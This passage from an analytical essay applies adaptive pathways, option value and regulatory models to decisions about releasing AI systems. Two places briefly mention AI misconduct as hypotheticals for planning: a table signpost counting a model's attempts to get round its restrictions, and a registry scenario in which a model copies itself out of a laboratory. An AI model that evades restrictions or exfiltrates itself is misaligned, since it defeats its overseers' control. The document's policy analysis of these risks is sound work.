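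The choice of models could also matter. The study uses five quite different estimates of climate damage, but both of its estimates of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same earlier model and differ mainly in when removing carbon from the air becomes possible. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If cutting emissions could turn out much more expensive than that model allows, the regret from cutting too fast would be larger, and the minimax-regret policy might cut emissions more slowly. The study also fixes its policies in advance, so they can't respond to anything learned before 2300.

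### Exploratory models for AI

Nobody appears to have published a completed model of this kind, with results, for a decision about releasing an AI system. The work so far consists of introductions and proposals. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the methods to researchers in AI governance and discusses how they could use simulations to look for robust policies.

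A more concrete proposal from 2026 is to build open software that simulates tens of thousands of futures, and think tanks could adapt it to test their own plans. The futures would include shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, with different assumptions about what happens to the chip factories and how other governments respond. According to the proposal, think tanks may be too busy to use the software, and if many of them relied on the same model, they would all make the same mistakes.

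It is harder to work out how actions lead to outcomes. The Colorado planners already had a detailed month-by-month simulation of their rivers and reservoirs. There is no similar simulation of how releasing a model that finds flaws would affect the world's software. In the PHP case, Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched. If that were typical, r would be at most about 0.5, and at 0.5 the formula gives a loss from full release whenever attackers could do less than 40 per cent of the harm with a rival's model. But the formula is invented. A different one could easily reverse the answer, and running this one through a million futures instead of 121 would not reveal the error.

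## Adaptive pathways

Testing a plan against hundreds of futures shows where it fails, but the developer still has to act before knowing which one will occur. An adaptive pathway postpones part of the decision. Planners choose a first action, list the actions that could follow, and agree in advance on what would make them switch.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) presents the best-known method for making such plans. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues developed it for Dutch water management, where nobody knows how fast the sea will rise or how much water people will need.

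### From objectives to a map

Planners first define success in numbers. For the Rhine delta, Haasnoot and colleagues required no floods for a century and water shortages no more than about once in ten years.

They then work out the conditions under which each possible action would stop meeting the objectives, which they call its adaptation tipping point. For example, a dike might protect a town until the sea has risen by half a metre. The date when an action reaches its tipping point is its sell-by date, which only has to be roughly right. The dike lasts a century if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, and 50 years if it rises by 10. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree that the dike protects the town up to half a metre, so they can plan together without settling their dispute.

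Tipping points also depend on the objective. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing Dutch plan for fresh water would last about 30 years. Later modelling gave about 50 years if a shortage once in ten years is acceptable. They add that policymakers sometimes prefer vague targets, which make it hard to tell when an action has failed.

Next, the planners draw the actions as a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where they can transfer to another line. In one invented example, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every future. Action B would last only about five years before the planners had to switch again. Action C would last the century in every future except one, so choosing it is risky, but the map shows which actions they could still switch to if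 it fails.

Every route on the map meets the objectives, so people choose among them by cost and side effects. In the Rhine case, Haasnoot and colleagues imagined three kinds of people: those who trusted government control, those who trusted environmental protection, and those who trusted markets. The three groups preferred different routes later on, but all could accept the same first step.

The finished plan lists the first action, the steps needed now to keep later options open, and the signposts and triggers. A signpost is a quantity that the planners monitor, and a trigger is the value at which they change the plan. The trigger must come before the tipping point because the next action can take a long time. A new dike, for example, takes years to build. Planners respond to some triggers by correcting the plan and to others by taking advantage of good news. If the plan's basic assumptions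 turn out to be wrong, they start again.

### The Thames Estuary

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London that keeps storm tides out of the city. Together with 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and smaller gates, it protects 1.42 million people. The Environment Agency, the public body in charge, published a pathway plan for these defences in 2012. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the plan's thresholds, with heights in metres above the national reference level.

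| Signpost | Threshold | What must be in place by then |
|---|---|---|
| Closures of the barrier per year, on average | 50 | Walls upstream raised by 0.5 m, with another 0.5 m in a later phase |
| Water level at Southend, near the sea, with a 0.1% chance in any year | 5.24 m | Defences downstream raised by 0.3 or 0.6 m |
| Water level at the barrier with a 0.1% chance in any year | 6.5 m | A better barrier, and defences downstream raised by another 1 to 1.5 m |

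Closures are limited to 50 because engineers need time between them to maintain the gates. Higher walls upstream let the agency leave the barrier open on more high tides, which brings the number of closures back down.

The agency has several options for the last threshold, including raising the gates, letting storm tides spill onto marshes, and building a new barrier with locks. It has not yet had to choose. In its 2012 plan, the agency favoured improving the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By the 2023 review, the costs and benefits of all the options had become much more similar, so the agency kept all of them open.

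The dates have changed too. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) gives 2065 as the original deadline for raising the walls upstream. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates future closures and takes account of tidal cycles as well as sea level. The model helped bring that deadline forward to 2050. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also moved the decision about the barrier from 2050 to 2040, so that the chosen option can be working by 2070. Planning the work downstream turned out to need 10 to 15 years instead of 5, so it had to begin between 2025 and 2030 to meet a deadline of 2040.

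Estuary planners have the advantage of a slowly rising sea. At Southend it rose by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, which is less than 2 centimetres in the five years between the agency's reviews. Even so, some signposts are hard to interpret. River flows seem to be increasing, but the agency cannot yet tell whether the change is lasting or due to chance.

### Two methods on one river

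*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) applies both methods to the Waas, an imaginary river based on a stretch of the Rhine. It evaluates plans drawn from 20 possible measures, such as higher dikes and houses on stilts, by deaths, flood damage and cost over a century.

The Robust Decision Making analysis began by simulating 5,000 futures without any new measures. Damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them, and 91 per cent of those combined severe climate change with urban growth. The analysis then improved one policy over several rounds. The final plan raises the dikes to withstand a flow expected once in 500 years, and raises them to the once-in-1,000-years standard only if the river shows signs of severe climate change. The signpost is the number of low-flow days a year, averaged over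 30 years, because large floods are so rare and irregular that a trend in them takes very long to detect.

To find the pathways, an algorithm tested 1,000 sequences of measures in 200 futures each and kept 11. This took 200,000 runs of the model, against 70,000 for the 14 policies in the Robust Decision Making analysis. None of the 11 pathways was best on every criterion, and the cheaper ones generally allowed more deaths and damage. The only solution that appeared in both analyses was raising the dikes to the once-in-1,000-years standard. When Kwakkel and colleagues scored the final plan from Robust Decision Making by the algorithm's criteria, none of the 11 pathways beat it on every criterion.

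They concluded that the methods complement each other. Robust Decision Making is better at identifying what to monitor, and the pathway search compares many more sequences of measures. But each of the 11 pathways moves to its next measure only after a flood of a given size, because the algorithm could choose only from rules of that kind. A plan with such rules would be useless for an AI system whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe, though adaptive pathways can also use rules that trigger a change before any damage occurs.

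### A pathway with four steps

Consider again the model that finds software flaws, and suppose the objective is that it prevents more harm than it enables. In the invented formula used earlier, r is the share of vulnerable machines that owners repair before attackers reach them, and k is the share of the harm that attackers would do anyway with other models. Public access breaks even when

r = 100(1 − k) / [60 + 100(1 − k)].

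If attackers have no alternative, k is 0 and the tipping point is at r = 0.625. Below that, public access does more harm than good.

The developer could widen access in four steps. The figures in this table are illustrations, not recommendations.

| Step | Signpost | Begin when | Step back when | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Attempts by the model to get round its restrictions | None in 1,000 test tasks | One in real use | Shut the model down |
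| Vetted organisations | Share of reported flaws repaired within 30 days | Above 80% in an internal trial | Below 60% | Close the accounts, though members keep what they have learned |
| Hosted public access | r, estimated every month | Above 0.80 | Below 0.70 | Return to vetted organisations, though attackers keep what they have stolen |
| Downloadable weights | k, estimated by testing models that are already public | Above 0.95 for a year | Too late | None |

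The trigger for restricting public access is above the tipping point of 0.625 because the developer needs time to act before r falls that far. If r could fall by 0.025 a month, the figures take two months to arrive, and restricting access takes another month, r could fall by 0.075 before the restriction takes effect. The trigger therefore has to be at least 0.70.

Estimates of r will also contain errors. If r is really 0.75 and each monthly estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate falls below 0.70 in about 16 per cent of months. The developer then has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Waiting for two low estimates in a row reduces that to 22 per cent, but delays a response by a month. If the developer raises the trigger to 0.725 to make up for the delay, the chance of a false alarm rises to 59 per cent.

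Limited access also has a tipping point, because keeping the model among vetted organisations works only while attackers have nothing similar. Once a rival's model brings k to 0.5, the tipping point for public access drops from 0.625 to about 0.45, and the developer can lower the two triggers for public access by the same amount. If it kept the old triggers, it would deny defenders the model while attackers used the rival's.

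Publication has the strictest condition because the developer cannot reverse it if the estimate of k is wrong. At k = 0.95, owners need to repair only 8 per cent of the machines in time for releasing the model to break even.

### What the method needs

Adaptive pathways depend on a signal that arrives before the damage. Attacks on PHP began four days before the emergency fixes came out, so a monthly count of attacks would have arrived too late. Policymakers could follow the example of the low-flow signpost on the Waas and watch something that happens often and changes early, such as how quickly maintainers install repairs. This works only if the frequent events and the rare disaster have the same cause. Repair times, for example, are very weak evidence of whether one user in a million is planning an attack on a power grid.

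The signal must also come early enough to act on. A developer can restrict a hosted model within hours, but only if it has decided beforehand what to restrict and who gives the order. Restricting the model will take longer as hospitals and companies come to rely on it, because they will need warning before they lose access.

The first three steps can be reversed only while nobody has copied the weights. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that a laboratory can delay releasing a dangerous model if its weights are secure, but that the delay achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen them.

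Finally, the plan must oblige someone to act. In the Thames plan, the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* gives the agency duties with deadlines, such as reviewing the options for the barrier by 2030. An AI developer loses revenue whenever it narrows access, so if it sets its own triggers, it has a motive to dismiss a bad figure as a measurement error.

### Triggers in both directions

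Flood planners know which way they will have to adapt. The Environment Agency can postpone a wall if the sea rises more slowly than expected, but it does not seriously expect to find that protecting London from floods does more harm than good. An AI developer that does not know whether a deployment policy will leave people better or worse off than the alternative would could learn that it should either widen or narrow access, so its plan needs triggers for both.

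If a plan can narrow access but never restore it, the effects of false alarms accumulate. Suppose a beneficial system has a 5 per cent chance each month of a false alarm that leads the developer to withdraw it. After two years, the chance that the developer has withdrawn the system is 71 per cent. In the running example, withdrawal forgoes a benefit of 60.

A plan that widens access whenever nothing has gone wrong is too permissive, because a stage without incidents is weak evidence of safety when the feared harm is rare. The plan should therefore widen access only when there is evidence of benefit, or evidence that the suspected cause of harm is absent.

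The two triggers also need a gap between them. If the developer opened public access above 0.70 and closed it below 0.70, small errors in the estimate would make access switch back and forth. In the table, the developer opens access above 0.80, closes it below 0.70, and makes no change in between. The developer should also set a date for reviewing any restriction, because a temporary one could otherwise become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

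### Building capacity before regulating

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, apply similar reasoning to governments. They argue that within ten years AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what its benefits and risks will be, and that governments will have to oversee it in some way. Since it takes years to hire experts and set up secure channels for information, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will not be ready to respond. Their strategy, radical optionality, is to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later.

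They want governments to require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, pay for safety testing, recruit specialists and help laboratories secure their model weights. They consider the burden on companies small. By their estimate, a reporting rule that the US government drafted and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also oppose banning state AI laws before a federal framework exists, since a ban would remove options without replacing them.

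These measures would provide earlier signals and shorten the time needed to act. The strategy also favours rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, but it leaves the choice of conditions to future regulators. Governments are supposed to act once regulation is clearly needed, but people who disagree about whether AI does more good than harm will reach that conclusion at very different times. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise everyone will agree on when regulation is necessary. A reader commented that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem.

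A condition fixed in law can become outdated quickly. Winter and Bullock give the example of a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency update such definitions, though they accept that this weakens democratic control.

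Waiting is not neutral either. Winter and Bullock defend it partly on the grounds that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, which amounts to a guess that AI's effects will be good. They also warn that regulations are hard to undo, but a legislature can repeal a bad law, even if slowly, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A government that postpones all restrictions can still legislate later, but by then it may be unable to control a particular model.

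The most serious objection to this capacity is that governments could abuse the powers it gives them. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on it, because even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the money. This assumes that the only harm it can do is waste money. If it had a 5 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 and an equal chance of causing a loss of 1,000 by helping a government entrench itself, its expected value would be zero before subtracting the money spent on it.

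They left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of this danger. They think the US government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation, but add that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. They reply that safety testing and better hiring do little to help a government oppress anyone, and that elected bodies should supervise the agencies. This reply is fairly convincing for testing, but weaker for agencies that can rewrite their own rules, especially if the elected government is the one abusing them.

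### Regulation by periodic review

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (George Washington University, 2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. Regulators would review each rule at regular intervals and update it as they learned more. The paper treats regulations, like technologies, as having both benefits and risks, so a regulator may be as unsure whether a rule will do more good than harm as a developer is about a release.

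Reviewing policy on a fixed schedule suits the Thames, where little changes in five years. AI policy would need much more frequent reviews, or triggers that could start a review early. Regulators also cannot learn much from regular reviews about a catastrophe that has never happened. The paper proposes a separate approach for extreme outcomes, in which regulators first specify the outcomes and then plan for them using scenarios.

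Its most useful addition for pathways is the category of "reactive" risks, which arise when people evade or resist a rule. If a regulator restricts a hosted model after a certain number of reported incidents, the developer has a reason to report fewer. If the restriction works, some users will move to downloadable models that nobody can monitor. Reported incidents, the signpost in this case, may then fall while the harm grows. The paper recommends that regulators prepare to cope with such harm as well as try to prevent it. Coping is also the only kind of response left after a developer has published a model's weights.

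### A registry of response plans

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) focuses on who is obliged to act. The leading laboratories already have internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but they do not know how other laboratories, cloud providers or governments would respond to the same event. They might have to discuss their responses for the first time during a crisis.

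One proposal is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, for example one in which a model copies itself out of a laboratory but cannot improve itself. Laboratories, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The registry would compare the plans and point out gaps, such as two companies relying on a cloud provider that has no plan to help either of them.

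Organisations that filed good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they did nothing. The bond would have to exceed what they would gain by not acting. A company that earns $500 million by keeping a model online for another three months will not withdraw it to save a $50 million bond.

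Companies would also write their own triggers, so they could choose values they never expect to reach. To address this, Mengesha proposes scoring the quality of the plans, which gives the panel a great deal of influence. He acknowledges that companies or officials could capture the panel, that organisations might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. False alarms would add to the pressure to relax the triggers, and missed signals would let harm build up.

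Mengesha describes the registry mainly as a way to respond to harm, and this affects the choice of triggers. He discusses a rule proposed by Anthropic that would let a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without them. He welcomes the rule's conditional form but objects that it relaxes a commitment instead of reducing harm. In the four-step pathway, however, a rise in k is a legitimate reason to widen access, because withholding the model then prevents less harm. But each company could cite the others' releases as its reason, and all of them could then relax safeguards that none would have relaxed alone. A regulator could at least anticipate this by comparing the companies' plans in the registry.

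## Learning by releasing and learning by waiting

A plan with triggers helps only if the developer learns something before it has to act. The developer can learn more about what a system does by releasing it more widely, which economists call learning by doing. It can also learn by waiting, as researchers test the system and problems emerge in other companies' releases. A wider release exposes people to a possible harm and waiting delays a possible benefit, so the right speed of release depends on which way the developer will learn more.

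### Option value

Economists first studied the value of waiting in decisions about the environment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict a project, and Claude Henry described the same effect that year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest version. In each of two periods, a planner chooses whether to preserve a piece of land or build on it, and building is irreversible. At the start of the second period, the planner learns what the building is worth. Building in the first period commits the planner in both periods, while preserving the land leaves the choice open.

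Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose the system has a 0.7 probability of being beneficial. Its lifetime value is +60 if it is beneficial and −100 if it is harmful, with a tenth of that value falling in the first year. At the end of that year, the developer will learn which it is. Publishing now has an expected value of 12. If the developer waits, it will publish only if the system is beneficial, for a remaining value of 54. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 54 = 37.8, so the developer should wait.

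A developer that forgot it was going to learn anything would value waiting at only 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and would publish now. The difference between 37.8 and 10.8 is the option value, 27. If B(1, θ) is the later welfare from publishing in state θ and B(0, θ) the later welfare from not publishing, the option value is

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

This value is never negative, because a choice made after learning the state is at least as good as one made before. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. In this example, the developer should publish immediately only if the probability of benefit is above about 0.94, compared with 0.625 if there were nothing to learn.

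If the developer could withdraw a hosted system with no lasting effects, the threshold would stay at 0.625. The developer would get the news at the end of the year whether or not it released the system, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

Option value is easy to confuse with the net benefit of waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to correct an economist who had done so. Option value can be positive even when waiting is the worse choice. At a probability of 0.98, for example, it is 1.8, but publishing now is worth 56.8 and waiting is worth 52.9. Fisher and Hanemann also warn against adding option value as an extra benefit at the end of an analysis, because an analyst who has allowed for future learning has already counted it. Replacing every uncertain quantity with its average leaves it out.

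The OECD points out that uncertainty and irreversibility change the decision rule only if there is also an opportunity to learn more. If the developer learned nothing during the year of waiting, it would do better to publish now, for 12, than to wait, for 10.8. So a developer that delays a release because it is irreversible should be able to say what it expects to learn by waiting.

### A pilot that may detect the harm

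Sometimes the developer has to release the system to learn anything. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, oil companies off the coast of California can find out whether there is enough oil to sell only by drilling exploratory wells. In such cases, the chance to learn is a reason to do some development early. But they thought biologists could often study environmental damage without anyone building anything. The amount of development needed to get the information also matters, since a few wells may be enough.

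Suppose a developer first gives its system to 10 per cent of users. This pilot is worth +6 if the system is beneficial and −10 if it is harmful. Unless the pilot reveals harm, the developer then releases the system to everyone for a second, separate period, worth the usual +60 or −100. The pilot reveals harm with probability q if the system is harmful, and never if it is beneficial.

If the system is beneficial, the plan is worth 6 + 60 = 66. If it is harmful, the plan costs 10 in the pilot and then, with probability 1 − q, another 100. With a probability p of benefit, the expected value is

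66p − (1 − p)(10 + 100(1 − q)).

The table gives this value at both ends of a credence range from 0.4 to 0.8.

| Chance of detecting harm (q) | Value at p = 0.4 | Value at p = 0.8 | Plan beats withholding when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −39.6 | +30.8 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | −33.6 | +32.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −9.6 | +40.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.66 | 0 | +44.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | +14.4 | +48.8 | 0.23 |

Full release without a pilot is worth between −36 and +28 per period over this range, so we don't know whether its value is positive or negative. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the pilot plan is better than withholding at every probability in the range. People who disagree about whether the system is beneficial could therefore all accept the plan, provided they agree that q is above 0.66. At q = 0 the developer goes on to full release whatever happens, so the plan's value could again be positive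 or negative.

False alarms matter less than missed harm here. At q = 0.9, even if half of beneficial systems set off an alarm and never reached full release, the plan would still be worth +2.4 at the bottom of the range.

However, the pilot plan is not the best choice at every probability in the range. A developer with a hosted system could release it to everyone at once and withdraw it if harm appeared. With the same 90 per cent chance of detection, immediate full release is worth 74 at p = 0.8, while the pilot plan is worth 48.8. At p = 0.4, immediate full release is worth −18 and the pilot plan 14.4. Withholding is therefore impermissible under maximality, but the pilot plan and immediate full release are both permissible.

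A detection rate of 0.66 is also hard to reach for some harms. If one user in a million is dangerous, a pilot with a million users has about a 63 per cent chance of including one, so even a developer that noticed every attack would fall slightly short. Detection is much more likely for frequent harms, such as fraud.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a regulatory policy with the same two stages. The regulator first chooses between releasing the system immediately and testing it in a sandbox, a controlled setting with limited access. After a test, the regulator either allows public release or withdraws the system. They argue that a tax equal to the expected harm would not achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*,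 reaches a related conclusion for companies that buy AI. Rapid progress can be a reason to delay a full rollout, since a better system will soon be available, but it can also make pilots more valuable, since what a company learns about using AI in its own business remains useful.

### Waiting for a disaster that may never come

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology like generative AI when society learns about its dangers only by waiting. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, but many of its uses may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. If that happens, the sectors using it will want to switch back, but some will be unable to.

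If there is going to be a disaster, it strikes at a rate λ per year, however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without one is therefore mildly good news. The probability μ that a disaster is still to come falls according to Bayes' rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

A sector should adopt the new technology once

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (d − α)N/(ρ − G)].

N and O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, G and g are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from adopting the new technology today. On the right, μλ is the chance per year of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector will then be stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, discounted at the rate ρ. This loss is the old technology's output, which the sector gives up permanently, plus the damage d from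 the new technology, minus the new technology's output.

As μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where it could do the least damage. In their numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. With these figures, the formula gives the following path.

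| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is still to come | Sectors using the technology if it improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors using it if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In the version published in the *American Economic Review: Insights*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe the best adoption path as "gradual and typically convex", meaning that adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up. It is gradual because a society that adopted the technology everywhere at once could be unable to abandon it in half of all sectors. The expected damage is proportional to μ, so a fall from 4 to 2 per cent halves it, just as a fall from 20 to 10 per cent does.

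The last two columns show that, surprisingly, the technology that improves faster takes longer to reach every sector, almost 60 years compared with a little over 40. One reason is that the damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so a more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong. The other is that most of the benefits of a fast-improving technology lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

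Both reasons depend on the assumptions. The damage has to be large and grow with the technology's capabilities, and the discount rate has to be close to the growth rate. In the fast case, the gap between the two rates is only 0.2 percentage points. Acemoglu and Lensman show that adoption falls towards zero as this gap closes, which follows from the model but is hard to accept as advice. They describe the uncertainty about the parameters as huge, so the dates in the table deserve little weight.

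In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because each bears only part of the damage. Adoption may also happen in the wrong order across sectors. Tools that spread disinformation, for example, could be very profitable for a social media company but very bad for democracy. A uniform tax delays adoption but cannot correct the order. Another kind of sandbox can, by letting sectors with little potential for harm use the technology freely while the others wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation in their model, provided companies bear less than the full damage in every sector.

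### When only use reveals the harm

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that time alone reveals the danger. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. The model again has two periods. If a system is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the population using the system. Releasing a harmful system to 10 per cent of the population therefore gives a 10 per cent chance of detecting the harm, and withholding it teaches nothing.

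This assumption removes the case for starting with a small pilot. Suppose the system is harmful and a share x of users take part. The expected loss is 100x in the first period and 100(1 − x) in the second, because a larger pilot does more harm at first but makes that harm more likely to be detected before the second period. The total is 100 whatever the size of the pilot. If the system is beneficial, a larger pilot brings more benefit. The best first step is therefore to release to everyone or to no one. In the running example, the planner releases to everyone at once if the probability of benefit is above 0.45, well below the usual 0.625, because the planner can accept a small expected loss in the first period to learn whether the system is beneficial.

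That argument assumes the planner can withdraw the system. If withdrawal is impossible, the first group keeps using a harmful system in the second period, and the loss in the harmful state is 100(1 + x²) instead of 100. The best first step is then often a partial release.

| Probability of benefit | Best first release if the planner can withdraw the system | Best first release if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
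| 0.4 | None | None |
| 0.5 | Everyone | None |
| 0.6 | Everyone | 45% |
| 0.7 | Everyone | 70% |
| 0.8 | Everyone | Everyone |

Without learning, an expected-value planner would withhold at 0.6 and release to everyone at 0.7. When the release is irreversible, the chance to learn makes a pessimistic planner bolder and an optimistic one more cautious, as Gans finds in general. The chance to learn therefore gives an expected-value planner a reason for partial release that does not depend on regret or risk aversion.

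Whether to release widely, as Gans advises, or run a small pilot depends on how fast information grows with the number of users. A small pilot is clearly worthwhile if 10 per cent of users reveal 90 per cent of harmful systems, but not if they reveal only 10 per cent. Fisher and Hanemann made the same point about land, where the answer depends on how quickly the returns to further development diminish. For AI, the answer probably differs from one harm to another. A few thousand users will quickly find that a model gives bad medical advice, but a small group cannot show what happens to software maintainers when everyone reports flaws at once.

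Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to it. For instance, a test can show that a model writes good school essays, but not whether pupils will lose motivation over several years or find better ways to learn. Gans's model may make learning by doing look better than it is, since it assumes that a full release reveals any harm within one period, and some harms would take much longer to appear.

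*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses a related model to argue that making companies pay for harm after it occurs often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability gives companies a reason to consider possible harms before anyone has confirmed them. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so liability works least well for the worst harms.

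### When the regulator does not know what the firm will learn

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's, the regulator knows how information will arrive. Real regulators often don't, because the company developing an AI system runs its own tests, and outsiders may not know what it could find, how soon, or whether it would find anything. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy with the best worst-case outcome across every way the company might learn.

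In their model, a firm raises the level l of a technology, which could mean the size of its models or how widely it deploys them, and nobody can lower it again. The firm learns privately as the level rises, and can stop at any point. Firm and regulator start with the same probability that the technology is beneficial. At any given belief, the firm would go at least as far as the regulator would want, for instance because it does not bear all the harm. The regulator sets a charge that depends only on the level at which the firm stops, and solves

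max over charges of [ min over learning processes of the regulator's expected welfare, including revenue ].

The answer is to charge the firm a fixed fee for taking part, with no further charge as the level rises, and to set a quota it may not exceed.

For example, suppose the release level l runs from 0 to 1 and the probability of benefit is 0.5. If the technology is beneficial, the firm and society each gain 60l. If it is harmful, the firm loses 20l and society loses 20l + 80l², which is the usual 100 at full release. The firm expects to gain 20l, so without regulation it chooses full release (l = 1), and society expects to lose 20.

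The regulator sets the quota l to maximize the sum of the two expected payoffs, 40l − 40l², which is largest at l = 0.5. The charge equals the firm's expected profit at that quota, which is 10. The firm is then only just willing to take part, and society's expected payoff is 10.

The worst case is that the firm learns nothing, because anything it learns can only improve the outcome. If it learns that the technology is harmful, it stops before reaching the quota. Society also wants it to stop, since society would lose even more than the firm if it continued. The charge does not distort this decision, because the firm has already paid it. If the firm learns that the technology is beneficial, it continues up to the quota, and society gains more than expected.

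In this example, the charge leads the regulator to accept more risk. Without revenue, it would choose a level of 0.25. It allows 0.5 because a unit of revenue counts as much as a unit of welfare in the formula, so revenue offsets the additional expected harm. A regulator that did not think revenue could offset such harm would want a lower quota. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that their analysis can also give revenue less weight.

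### Weak optimism

The quota sometimes stops a firm that has good evidence of benefit. Koh and Sanguanmoo justify this by the danger of weak optimism, which is when a firm is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same belief would want to stop. In the example, at a level of 0.5, the firm wants to continue if the probability of benefit is above 0.25, but continuing is worthwhile for society only if it is above 0.625. The regulator therefore learns little from the firm's willingness to continue about whether the firm's evidence puts the probability above 0.625.

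A linear tax, which charges the same amount for each unit of l, does not solve this problem. Suppose now that the technology can grow without limit and the regulator charges 20 per unit. The firm will continue if it thinks the probability of benefit is above 0.5. Suppose an early test either proves harm or, much more often, raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.51. After the second result, each further unit brings the firm a small expected profit, so it never stops. Society's expected welfare, including the tax, is then

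40.8l − 39.2l².

That is +1.6 at a level of 1, about −3,500 at a level of 10 and about −388,000 at a level of 100. The revenue rises in proportion to l while the harm rises with the square of l, so the expected loss has no limit. A higher tax would only mean that the test had to be more encouraging before the same thing happened. At 60 per unit, the firm would not develop even a technology it knew to be beneficial. A tax that rose steeply enough with l would limit the loss, and the hard quota is the extreme form of such a tax.

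Losses can be unlimited only if the technology's scale has no limit. The share of people using a system cannot exceed 1, so this argument is about making ever more powerful systems rather than giving one system to more people.

For a wide class of policies without a hard quota, Koh and Sanguanmoo also work out which way of learning would be worst for society. In that case, the firm learns nothing at first, and then bad news arrives just often enough that its absence keeps the firm barely willing to continue. They think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because confidence grows as long as no disaster happens.

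The policy resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which firms may experiment within a limit without facing all the usual rules. Financial regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes by 2020, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. If the regulator also learns as the technology develops, the best quota changes with the regulator's own beliefs and does not depend on what the firm says it has discovered. A regulator with more expertise can therefore set a better quota.

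### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) later extended the analysis to both kinds of learning. In its model, what anyone knows depends on the level l that the technology has reached and on the date t. A higher level reveals more, and so does a later date. Some effects become visible only when the level is high enough and the date is late enough. For example, a side effect may appear only after many people have used a product for years. The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. It chooses a path of levels that can rise or stay the same from one period to the next but never fall.

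The regulator's policy is an adaptive speed limit, which sets a cap for each period:

charge in period t = 0 if the level is at or below cap(t), and infinite otherwise.

To find the caps, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. It chooses the path that maximises

E[ Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μ, l) ],

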